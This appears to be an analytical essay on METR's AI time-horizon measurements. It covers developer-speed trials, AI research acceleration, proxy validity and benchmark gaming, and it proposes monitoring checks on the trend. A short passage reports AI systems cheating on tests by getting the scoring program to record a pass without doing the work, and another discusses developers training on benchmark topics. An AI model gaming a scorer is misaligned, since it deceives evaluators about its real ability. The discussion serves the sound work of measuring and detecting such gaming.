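Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues ran the largest test of human time outside METR's suite in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). They started from the US Department of Labor's list of job tasks and kept those where GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time. They collected 12,078 written examples of 6,648 of these tasks and had five of 41 AI systems respond to each example. People with experience of the work said how long the task would take and rated the responses from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see them. A rating of 7 or more means the manager could use the response without edits.

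The AI systems reached that standard 60% of the time. They matched an average worker in 49.7% of cases and did better in 27%. But their success depended little on how long a task takes a human. Making a task ten times longer lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which takes a success rate of 60% down to about 53%. When Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's data, the drop was 1.08, which would take 60% down to 34%. They found no statistically significant relationship between task length and success in 11 of the 22 occupation groups. Even for computing and mathematical jobs, the drop was only 0.29.

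Such a flat curve makes the time horizon almost useless as a summary. The line for all 41 systems together crosses 50% success at about 100 hours, while METR's horizon for GPT-5, one of the best systems of the period, was 3.6 hours. Raising the success rate by 2.5 percentage points at every task length would multiply the 100 hours by 2.3.

The flat curve also changes what a doubling time means. If the log-odds of success at any given length rise by δ a month, and fall by β when the length goes up tenfold, the doubling time is

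0.301 × β / δ

months, where 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. Mertens and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's 3.6. Yet in the 15 months to the third quarter of 2025, success on tasks of an hour and a half went only from 60% to 70%. With METR's steeper curve, the same doubling time would have taken it from 60% to 90%. For this reason Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate. A company that wants to know how much of its present work AI can do should too.

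METR's shortest tasks explain little of the difference between the two curves, since leaving them out reduces METR's slope only from 1.08 to 0.99. Workers' rough guesses about task lengths also flatten their curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the guesses would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the gap. They think the kind of task matters more, because METR's tasks usually have a definite right answer.

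The survey's design may also matter. Each prompt had to contain all the information needed, and the AI systems had to answer in 700 words or fewer. As Mertens and colleagues point out, the word limit should have hurt long tasks most, although 84% of the answers were under 600 words. Supplying the information could have helped long tasks most, because if most of a three-day job is finding things out, putting the findings in the prompt leaves a much shorter job.

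### Developers' speed in two trials

METR has twice measured an outcome that employers care about, the time experienced developers need for their own work. Developers listed tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The first trial covered 16 developers and 246 tasks between February and June 2025. The second began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported both sets of results in February.

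| Trial | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval | Horizon of leading systems on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 3.6 to 5.3 hours (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | Same |

In early 2025, AI systems with a one-hour horizon slowed these developers down. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

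By late 2025, horizons were about four to five times as long, and the estimates had moved in the expected direction. For the returning developers, the estimated ratio of time with AI to time without it fell 31%, from 1.19 to 0.82, though the earlier figure includes six developers who didn't return. Both later intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

METR considers the later results unreliable for estimating the size of the change, mainly because developers were reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably discouraged others from taking part. Losing the developers and tasks that AI would help most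 lowers the measured speedup, so METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

Surveys avoid these problems but rely on people's impressions. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. Between March 2025 and March 2026, the proxy, the best time horizon, rose about twelvefold, from about one hour to about 12, while the reported outcome rose by about half. METR is sceptical of the size of these estimates, with good reason given the results of the first trial.

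### Fewer interventions that each take longer

Thomas Kwa explains in METR's note on the method's limits that doubling an AI system's horizon does not necessarily halve the human work. The system may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to sort out.

On a 40-hour job, an AI system with a two-hour horizon might need help 20 times, for half an hour each time, which adds up to ten hours of human work. With a four-hour horizon, it would need help ten times. If each intervention still took half an hour, the total would fall to five hours. If each took 45 minutes, the total would be seven and a half hours, and if each took an hour, it would still be ten.

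More generally, if the number of interventions is proportional to 1/h, where h is the horizon, and the time each one takes is proportional to h^k, then total human time is proportional to h^(k−1). When the horizon grows from two hours to 16, the ten hours fall to 1.25 if k is 0 and to 3.5 if k is 0.5, but stay at ten if k is 1. Explaining the job and checking the result add hours that may not shrink as the horizon grows. Gains can also be sudden, because nobody has to stay available once a system needs no help.

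To measure this, Kwa wants records of how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and writing code themselves, across tasks of different lengths and AI systems with different horizons. Screen recordings could provide this data, but the runs behind METR's chart can't, because the AI systems in them work without human help.

Some jobs are also worth handing over only if the AI system succeeds at least 98% of the time. The hypothetical system introduced earlier, with a 50% horizon of 64 minutes, would have a 98% horizon of about 17 seconds if its logistic curve still held at that success rate, but this figure is too unreliable to use. Kwa estimates that measuring even a 99% horizon directly would take around 300 very varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

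### Research speed at Anthropic

The speed of AI research may be the outcome with the largest consequences. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings.

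The public evidence comes mostly from the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause.

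The ratio of 1.9, like any claim that progress has sped up, depends on the index's points being evenly spaced. If a point above the October 2025 level took only two-thirds as much improvement as a point below it, the true ratio would be about 1.3. Uneven spacing is a real concern because Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks.

Including models from all developers lowers the ratio to 1.4. METR says that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the second explanation is right, the index fails Prentice's second condition as a proxy for ability, because two models with the same score would differ in ability depending on who made them.

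Readers can't check most of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the researchers found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The redacted evidence may well strengthen the case, but the published case is about benchmark scores. Epoch AI likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and warned that other work might not have sped up as much.

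Getting from the index to researchers' productivity takes more assumptions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if capabilities are improving twice as fast without extra growth in computing power, research methods must be improving two to three times as fast. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments matter about equally, so that the pace of research is proportional to

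√(labour × computing power)

If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, two to three times the pace of progress requires four to nine times the labour. Cotra estimates roughly ten times after allowing for good ideas getting harder to find, which is close to the twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

The estimate depends heavily on the square root. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the range of four to nine would become 2.7 to 4.8, and with an exponent of 0.3 it would become 10 to 39. Cotra says the estimate is very uncertain. Its agreement with the staff's reports adds only a little support, given how wrong the developers in METR's first trial were about their own speed. In July, Kwa (2026) instead started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024, and calculated that coding agents alone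 must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. That calculation assumes a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and other METR staff disagree with it.

### Estimating the link

Medical researchers have compared many trials to find surrogate outcomes that work. In 2005 Daniel Sargent and colleagues collected 18 trials of colon cancer treatments, with 20,898 patients, to test whether researchers could count patients alive without a recurrence after three years instead of waiting five years to count survivors. Treatments that did more to prevent recurrence also did more to prevent death, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two effects. In 23 of 25 comparisons between treatments, both measures led to the same conclusion. This is much better evidence than a correlation across patients because each comparison tested an intervention.

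To test this link for time horizons, a researcher would choose an outcome, such as the share of an AI system's code changes that maintainers accept without edits, and measure it for many systems with known horizons. The example below uses five invented systems, each tested on the same number of changes.

| Horizon | Share accepted | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20% | 20% |
| 2 hours | 36% | 33% |
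| 4 hours | 30% | 33% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 60% | 60% |

The fitted curve comes from isotonic regression, which fits the data as closely as possible with a curve that never falls as the proxy rises. Here it only averages the second and third results, because the third is lower than the second.

Isotonic regression uses the order of the horizons and ignores their sizes. If we multiply every horizon by five, square it or replace it with any other increasing series, the fitted shares stay the same. A new system that lies between the last two on one scale lies between them on all the others, so the forecast for it is between 50% and 60% in every case. An arbitrary unit does no harm to this forecast. (Timing a different group of people could do harm, because it might change the order of the systems.)

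The unit matters again when a new system's horizon is beyond the observed range. For a system with a 32-hour horizon, order alone implies only that maintainers will accept at least 60% of its changes. A more precise forecast requires extending the curve, which requires a scale. The share accepted rose by ten points between 8 and 16 hours. Adding ten points for each further doubling gives 70% at 32 hours and 80% at 64, while adding ten points for every eight hours gives 80% at 32 hours and an impossible 120% at 64. Both rules fit the last two results, so choosing between them requires data from longer horizons or a good theory of how the outcome depends on the horizon.

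Even within the fitted range, the forecaster should test the curve on systems left out of the fit, preferably the newest ones, and compare its predictions with those of a curve based on release date alone. Horizons have risen almost every year, as has nearly everything else about AI, so horizons and job performance will correlate even if they have little to do with each other. The horizon improves on release date as a predictor only if systems with unusually long horizons for their date also do unusually well at the job. Including systems from several developers would also help show whether the developer makes a difference among systems with equal horizons.

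METR's two developer trials fall far short of this. Their results cover two periods and have wide intervals, and the leading systems in the second period had horizons of about five hours at most. The best horizon is now 27 hours, so using the trials to predict how much today's systems speed up developers requires extrapolating beyond the data.

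## Checking whether a trend that has held will keep holding

A trend can pass a backtest, match real outcomes for years and then fail because the conditions behind it have changed. A well-known case is Google Flu Trends, which used Google searches to estimate how many Americans had flu.

### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects reports from doctors on the share of visits that involve flu-like symptoms, and publishes the figures one to two weeks late. Google wanted to estimate the same figures within a day. Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues described the method in *Nature* in 2009. They took the 50 million most common searches in the United States and tested how closely the weekly frequency of each had followed the CDC's figures since 2003. Starting with the closest match, they added searches until the fit stopped improving, at 45 searches. A single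 equation then converted the frequency of those searches into a share of doctors' visits.

Ginsberg and colleagues' estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures for weeks left out of the fit. This was an excellent result for a backtest.

The estimates first failed in the spring of 2009, when swine flu arrived outside the usual season and they were much too low. Google revised the model that September. But from August 2011 the estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks, and at the peak of the 2012–13 winter they were about double the CDC's figures. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

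In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer and colleagues diagnosed two problems with Google's flu model. Google had 50 million searches to choose from and only 1,152 data points to match, so some searches were bound to fit by chance or because they peaked in the same season as flu. Searches about high-school basketball, for example, also peak in winter. A model that partly detects winter works well while flu comes in winter, but not when it comes in spring.

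The second problem was that Google kept changing its search engine. It began to suggest related searches, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes probably increased flu searches even when flu itself had not increased. News coverage may also have worried healthy people into searching, but Lazer and colleagues doubted that it could explain two years of overestimates.

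They also compared Flu Trends with a simple projection from CDC figures that were two weeks old. Flu Trends' average error was 56% larger than the projection's. Combining the two methods gave an average error a quarter smaller than the projection's, so the searches still contained useful information. An estimate that was too high one week was also usually too high the next, so Google could have corrected much of the error by keeping track of it.

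### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

In the 1970s, economists had described two general reasons for such failures. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone relies on them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In Britain, growth in the money supply had seemed a useful guide to inflation. When governments set targets for it, banks and borrowers changed how they held and lent money, and money growth became a much less reliable guide.

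Robert Lucas argued more broadly in 1976 that the relations economists find in past data depend on how people behaved under the policies of the time, so a new policy can change those relations. In the 1950s and 1960s, for instance, American unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. But if a government accepted permanently higher inflation to keep unemployment low, workers and firms would come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices, and it would no longer keep unemployment low.

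The two arguments apply to different parts of a forecast based on time horizons. Training on tasks like METR's could keep the horizon on its trend while systems' ability to do useful work falls behind, and anyone who checked only whether the horizon matched the forecast would miss the problem. The Lucas critique applies to the growth rate. Past growth in horizons depended on how much developers spent and how they trained their systems, so a chip shortage, a new law or a different training method could change the pace even if the horizon still measured exactly what it did before.

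### Training on the tasks

In the December 2025 LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 pointed out that the best horizons had been between one and four hours all year, and that METR's suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Most of these were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. METR had also published the topics of its tasks, so a developer who wanted a longer horizon could write training problems on the same topics or buy them from a data company.

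Developers could also do this without meaning to. OpenAI had openly worked on both skills for its coding systems, presumably because customers wanted them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results show how much a single topic can matter. It succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take one to two hours but none that take two to four, which lowered its estimated horizon to 59 minutes. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspected that Anthropic had held back from training on a skill with dangerous uses. If so, extra cybersecurity training would have lengthened the horizon without making the system better at long tasks in general.

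According to a comment on the post, GPT-5 completed about 70% of the tasks in METR's first suite and Claude Opus 4.5 about 75%. The suite has 170 tasks, so completing only eight or nine more doubled the horizon.

Other replies dealt mainly with a separate claim in the post, that METR's logistic curve almost guarantees an exponential trend. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, fitted a different curve and still got exponential growth. The employee attributed this to the tasks being spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of human time and to scores on them rising at a steady rate. Another reader assumed no overall curve and found a similar trend with wider intervals. Shash42 accepted that the curve mattered little, but still thought the overlap between METR's topics and developers' priorities was the bigger risk. One commenter defended the trend by citing its six-year record and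 similar trends on other benchmarks. Another replied that the industry has changed so much that six years of data are little help in judging the recent pace.

The replies make a good case that growth on METR's tasks is exponential, but they don't establish that the growth extends to tasks developers haven't been working on. Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that it does.

METR can test for the crudest form of gaming, which is training on the tasks. About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 are public, with a request that nobody train on them. In its March 2026 research note, METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. Most changed by 5 to 10%, some up and some down, but the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. That drop is three-quarters of a doubling, or nearly three months of progress at the current pace.

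Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of public machine-learning research tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 always completed and Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other optimisation tasks. METR therefore suspects that the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can move a horizon. That seems more likely, but the comparison can't rule out training on similar problems, because such training would raise scores on both public and private tasks.

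AI systems can also cheat during a test by getting the scoring program to record a pass without doing the work. METR looks for this using language models, keyword searches and human reviewers, according to its web page of current estimates. When it built TH1.1, it changed or removed some tasks because they made such cheating easy.

### Near the top of the suite

To locate a 50% horizon precisely, METR needs tasks that a system usually completes and tasks it usually fails. As systems improve, METR runs out of tasks they usually fail. The intervals below come from METR's comparison of its first two suites and, for Opus 4.6, from Cotra.

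| AI system | Suite | Horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | TH1.1 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | TH1.1 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | 11.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.1 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

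The long tasks added in TH1.1 made the interval for Opus 4.5 much narrower. METR released that suite on 29 January 2026 and added Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February, so the improvement at the frontier lasted about three weeks. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the current pace, so this one measurement could hardly show whether the trend had sped up or slowed down.

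METR's warning about horizons above 16 hours follows from the length of its tasks. On METR's suite, the odds of failure multiply by about 1.8 with each doubling of human time, and no task in TH1.1 takes longer than 30 hours. A system with a 16-hour horizon should therefore still complete about 37% of the longest tasks. Because the suite has no tasks that such a system nearly always fails, the fitted curve depends heavily on the system's results on shorter tasks.

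Because of that dependence, better results can lower the estimated horizon. When METR took the results for Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. The fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. If the curve gives a system a 99.9% chance of success on an easy task and the system fails, the penalty is ln(1000), or 6.9, about as much as for ten results on tasks where the curve gave a 50% chance. A few failures on easy tasks therefore make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

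Forcing all systems to share one slope makes the fit less sensitive to this. Of the methods METR compared, that version made the best predictions for tasks left out of the fit. It gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours instead of 12.

Opus 4.6 was clearly strong by any of these methods, and Cotra adds that it reliably completed four of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. But 19 tasks are too few to tell whether its horizon was 8 hours or 20.

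Longer tasks would solve the problem only until systems could complete those too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Kinniment and colleagues already put the best horizon at 27 hours, and at the current pace it would reach 32 in less than a month. If human timing costs a fixed amount per hour, the cost of timing tasks at the frontier doubles every 3.6 months, as the horizon does, and so grows tenfold a year. METR will probably have to rely more on estimated times, and errors in those estimates could bend the trend in the way derived earlier for stretched human times.

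### The change of slope in 2024

Both the time horizon and the ECI started rising faster in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth of horizons at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold since, which is 2.1 times as many doublings a year. Lewis argues that the two measures changing together may be weaker confirmation than it looks, because both moved to harder tests at about that time, which separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply.

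Test designers use "discrimination" to mean how sharply the odds of success on a task rise with ability. Suppose AI ability rises by one unit every year, and each unit adds 1 to the log-odds of success on easy tasks and 1.5 on hard tasks. An analyst who assumes that each unit adds 1 on both kinds of task will estimate that ability rises by one unit a year while the scores depend on the easy tasks, and by 1.5 units a year once they depend on the hard ones. Progress will seem to speed up by half even though it is steady.

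METR's suite has a join of this kind. Its shortest tasks are single steps that take seconds, and most of the others have many steps. Lewis finds that scores begin to rise faster roughly where systems have mastered the single steps, about a quarter of the way up the suite. If a long task is a chain of steps that must all succeed, a system that improves from 95% to 97% on each step improves from 36% to 54% on a chain of 20. In log-odds, the gain on the chain is 1.4 times the gain on a single step, and with 60 steps it would be 2.6 times.

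The ECI's benchmarks released since 2024 have about 1.5 times the discrimination of its older ones, and they lean towards mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Epoch's model gives every benchmark its own slope, so a difference in discrimination alone shouldn't distort its results. Lewis's argument about the ECI therefore depends on a further possibility, either that benchmark scores don't all follow the same S-shaped curve or that the newer benchmarks have tilted the index towards skills in which recent systems are especially strong.

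METR's model is more exposed, because it lets the slope differ between AI systems but not between groups of tasks. METR lists slopes for individual tasks among the reasonable changes it had not yet tried. It found that leaving out the shortest tasks changed its horizons by less than 10%, so the join has little effect on the horizons of recent systems. That result is less informative about the trend's slope before 2024, because the earliest systems could do little except the shortest tasks.

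The reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian doesn't settle the matter either. Their estimates of ability follow the logarithm of METR's horizons almost exactly, so correcting for the uneven relation between human time and difficulty doesn't remove the acceleration. But their model also gives all the tasks a single slope, and Lewis suspects that the slopes differ.

School testing has long had the same problem. To follow pupils from one grade to the next, publishers use vertical scaling, which puts the tests for neighbouring grades on one scale by including some of the same questions in both. The result can depend on the scaling method. Around 1980, the American publisher CTB switched one of its test series from an older method to item response theory. Pupils' scores spread further apart as they moved up the school on the old scale but drew closer together on the new one, so whether weaker pupils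 appeared to be catching up depended on the scale. Wendy Yen, a psychometrician at CTB, discussed this reversal in 1986.

Unlike schools, AI researchers can run the same system on every test as often as they like. But weak systems fail nearly all the hard tasks and strong systems complete nearly all the easy ones, so only the systems in between provide much information about how two tests compare. The ECI's data is also incomplete. Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 AI systems, and most of the systems have results on only a minority of the benchmarks.

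### Reasoning models as the rival explanation

The more common explanation is that progress really did speed up. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, mostly on problems whose answers a program can check. That would explain why Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that systems must solve without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not concentrated their reinforcement learning on such work.

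Lewis can explain the same result, because WeirdML is a single benchmark with low discrimination, so it has no point where an easy test is joined to a hard one. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a moderate change. The WeirdML results are therefore consistent with both explanations.

Small models and models without reasoning training could help separate the two explanations for the acceleration, because they reach the join between tests later than the best systems do. If the join causes the acceleration, any series of systems should start improving faster when it reaches a certain score, regardless of the date or training method. If reinforcement learning is the cause, the speedup should come when the developer adopts that training, whatever the systems' score at the time. An easier first step would be to refit METR's data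 with one slope for the short tasks and another for the long ones. If the bend in 2024 disappeared, Lewis's explanation that the join causes the acceleration would gain a lot of support.

Both explanations may be partly right. If METR's tasks differ in discrimination by the same factor of 1.5 as Epoch's benchmarks, and the whole difference carries over into the trend, then when the measured speedup is 2.1 times, the real speedup is about 1.4 times.

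The answer matters more for claims about the history of AI progress than for a forecast of next year's horizon. The best systems have been well past METR's join since 2024, so a line through their horizons does not cross it. But the forecast does depend on the next join, between TH1.1 and TH2, and on whether reinforcement learning can keep growing as a share of developers' spending. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown because of doubts about that growth.

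### A monitoring routine

Someone who relies on the trend can watch for these failures with four regular checks.

The first check is to keep some tasks secret, including their topics, and compare each new system's horizon on those tasks with its horizon on the rest. The secret tasks should cover kinds of work that developers have no special reason to practise. Leaving out METR's public tasks usually moves a horizon by 5 to 10%, and once moved it by 40% without clear evidence of gaming, so a gap in one system is weak evidence of training on the measure. A gap in the same direction across several systems would be much stronger evidence. Testers also have to replace the secret tasks from time to time, because repeated use makes leaks more likely.

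Another regular check is to re-time a sample of tasks with new people, assigned at random. This would test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, a bias ErnestScribbler could not test for. Suppose three new people complete each of ten one-hour tasks and ten 16-hour tasks. That would take about 510 hours and cost $25,000 to $51,000 at METR's hourly rates, before bonuses and failed attempts. If the original times also came from three people per task, and attempts vary as much as METR estimates, the ratio of long-task to short-task times would have to differ from the original by a factor of about 1.75 before chance became an unlikely explanation. A distortion of that size would change the doubling time by about 20%, so the sample would reveal only serious errors.

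When a new suite replaces an old one, testers should run some of the same systems on both, excluding any that fail or complete nearly every task on either suite. They should also change one thing at a time. METR changed its testing software as well as its tasks when it introduced TH1.1, so it ran five systems on the old tasks with both programs to separate the two effects. With the new software alone, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. METR could re-test only 14 of its 33 systems on the new suite, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. Testers can keep more systems in common between suites by running them on the new tasks before they are withdrawn.

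Finally, forecasters should write down in advance what would count as a break in the trend. From 27 hours in November 2026, the current trend implies 86 hours in May 2027 and 272 hours that November. Allowing an error of a factor of two in either direction gives ranges of 43 to 171 hours and 136 to 544 hours. If growth immediately fell back to threefold a year, the horizon would be 47 hours in May, still within the range, and 81 hours in November, well below it. A May result within the range therefore couldn't by itself rule out a return to the old pace.

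The written rule should treat any horizon above the suite's reliable limit as no result instead of a success. It should also track consecutive errors in the same direction, even small ones, because Flu Trends' estimates were too high for months before its errors became famous. Two such errors in a row would be a reasonable signal to fit a new growth rate.
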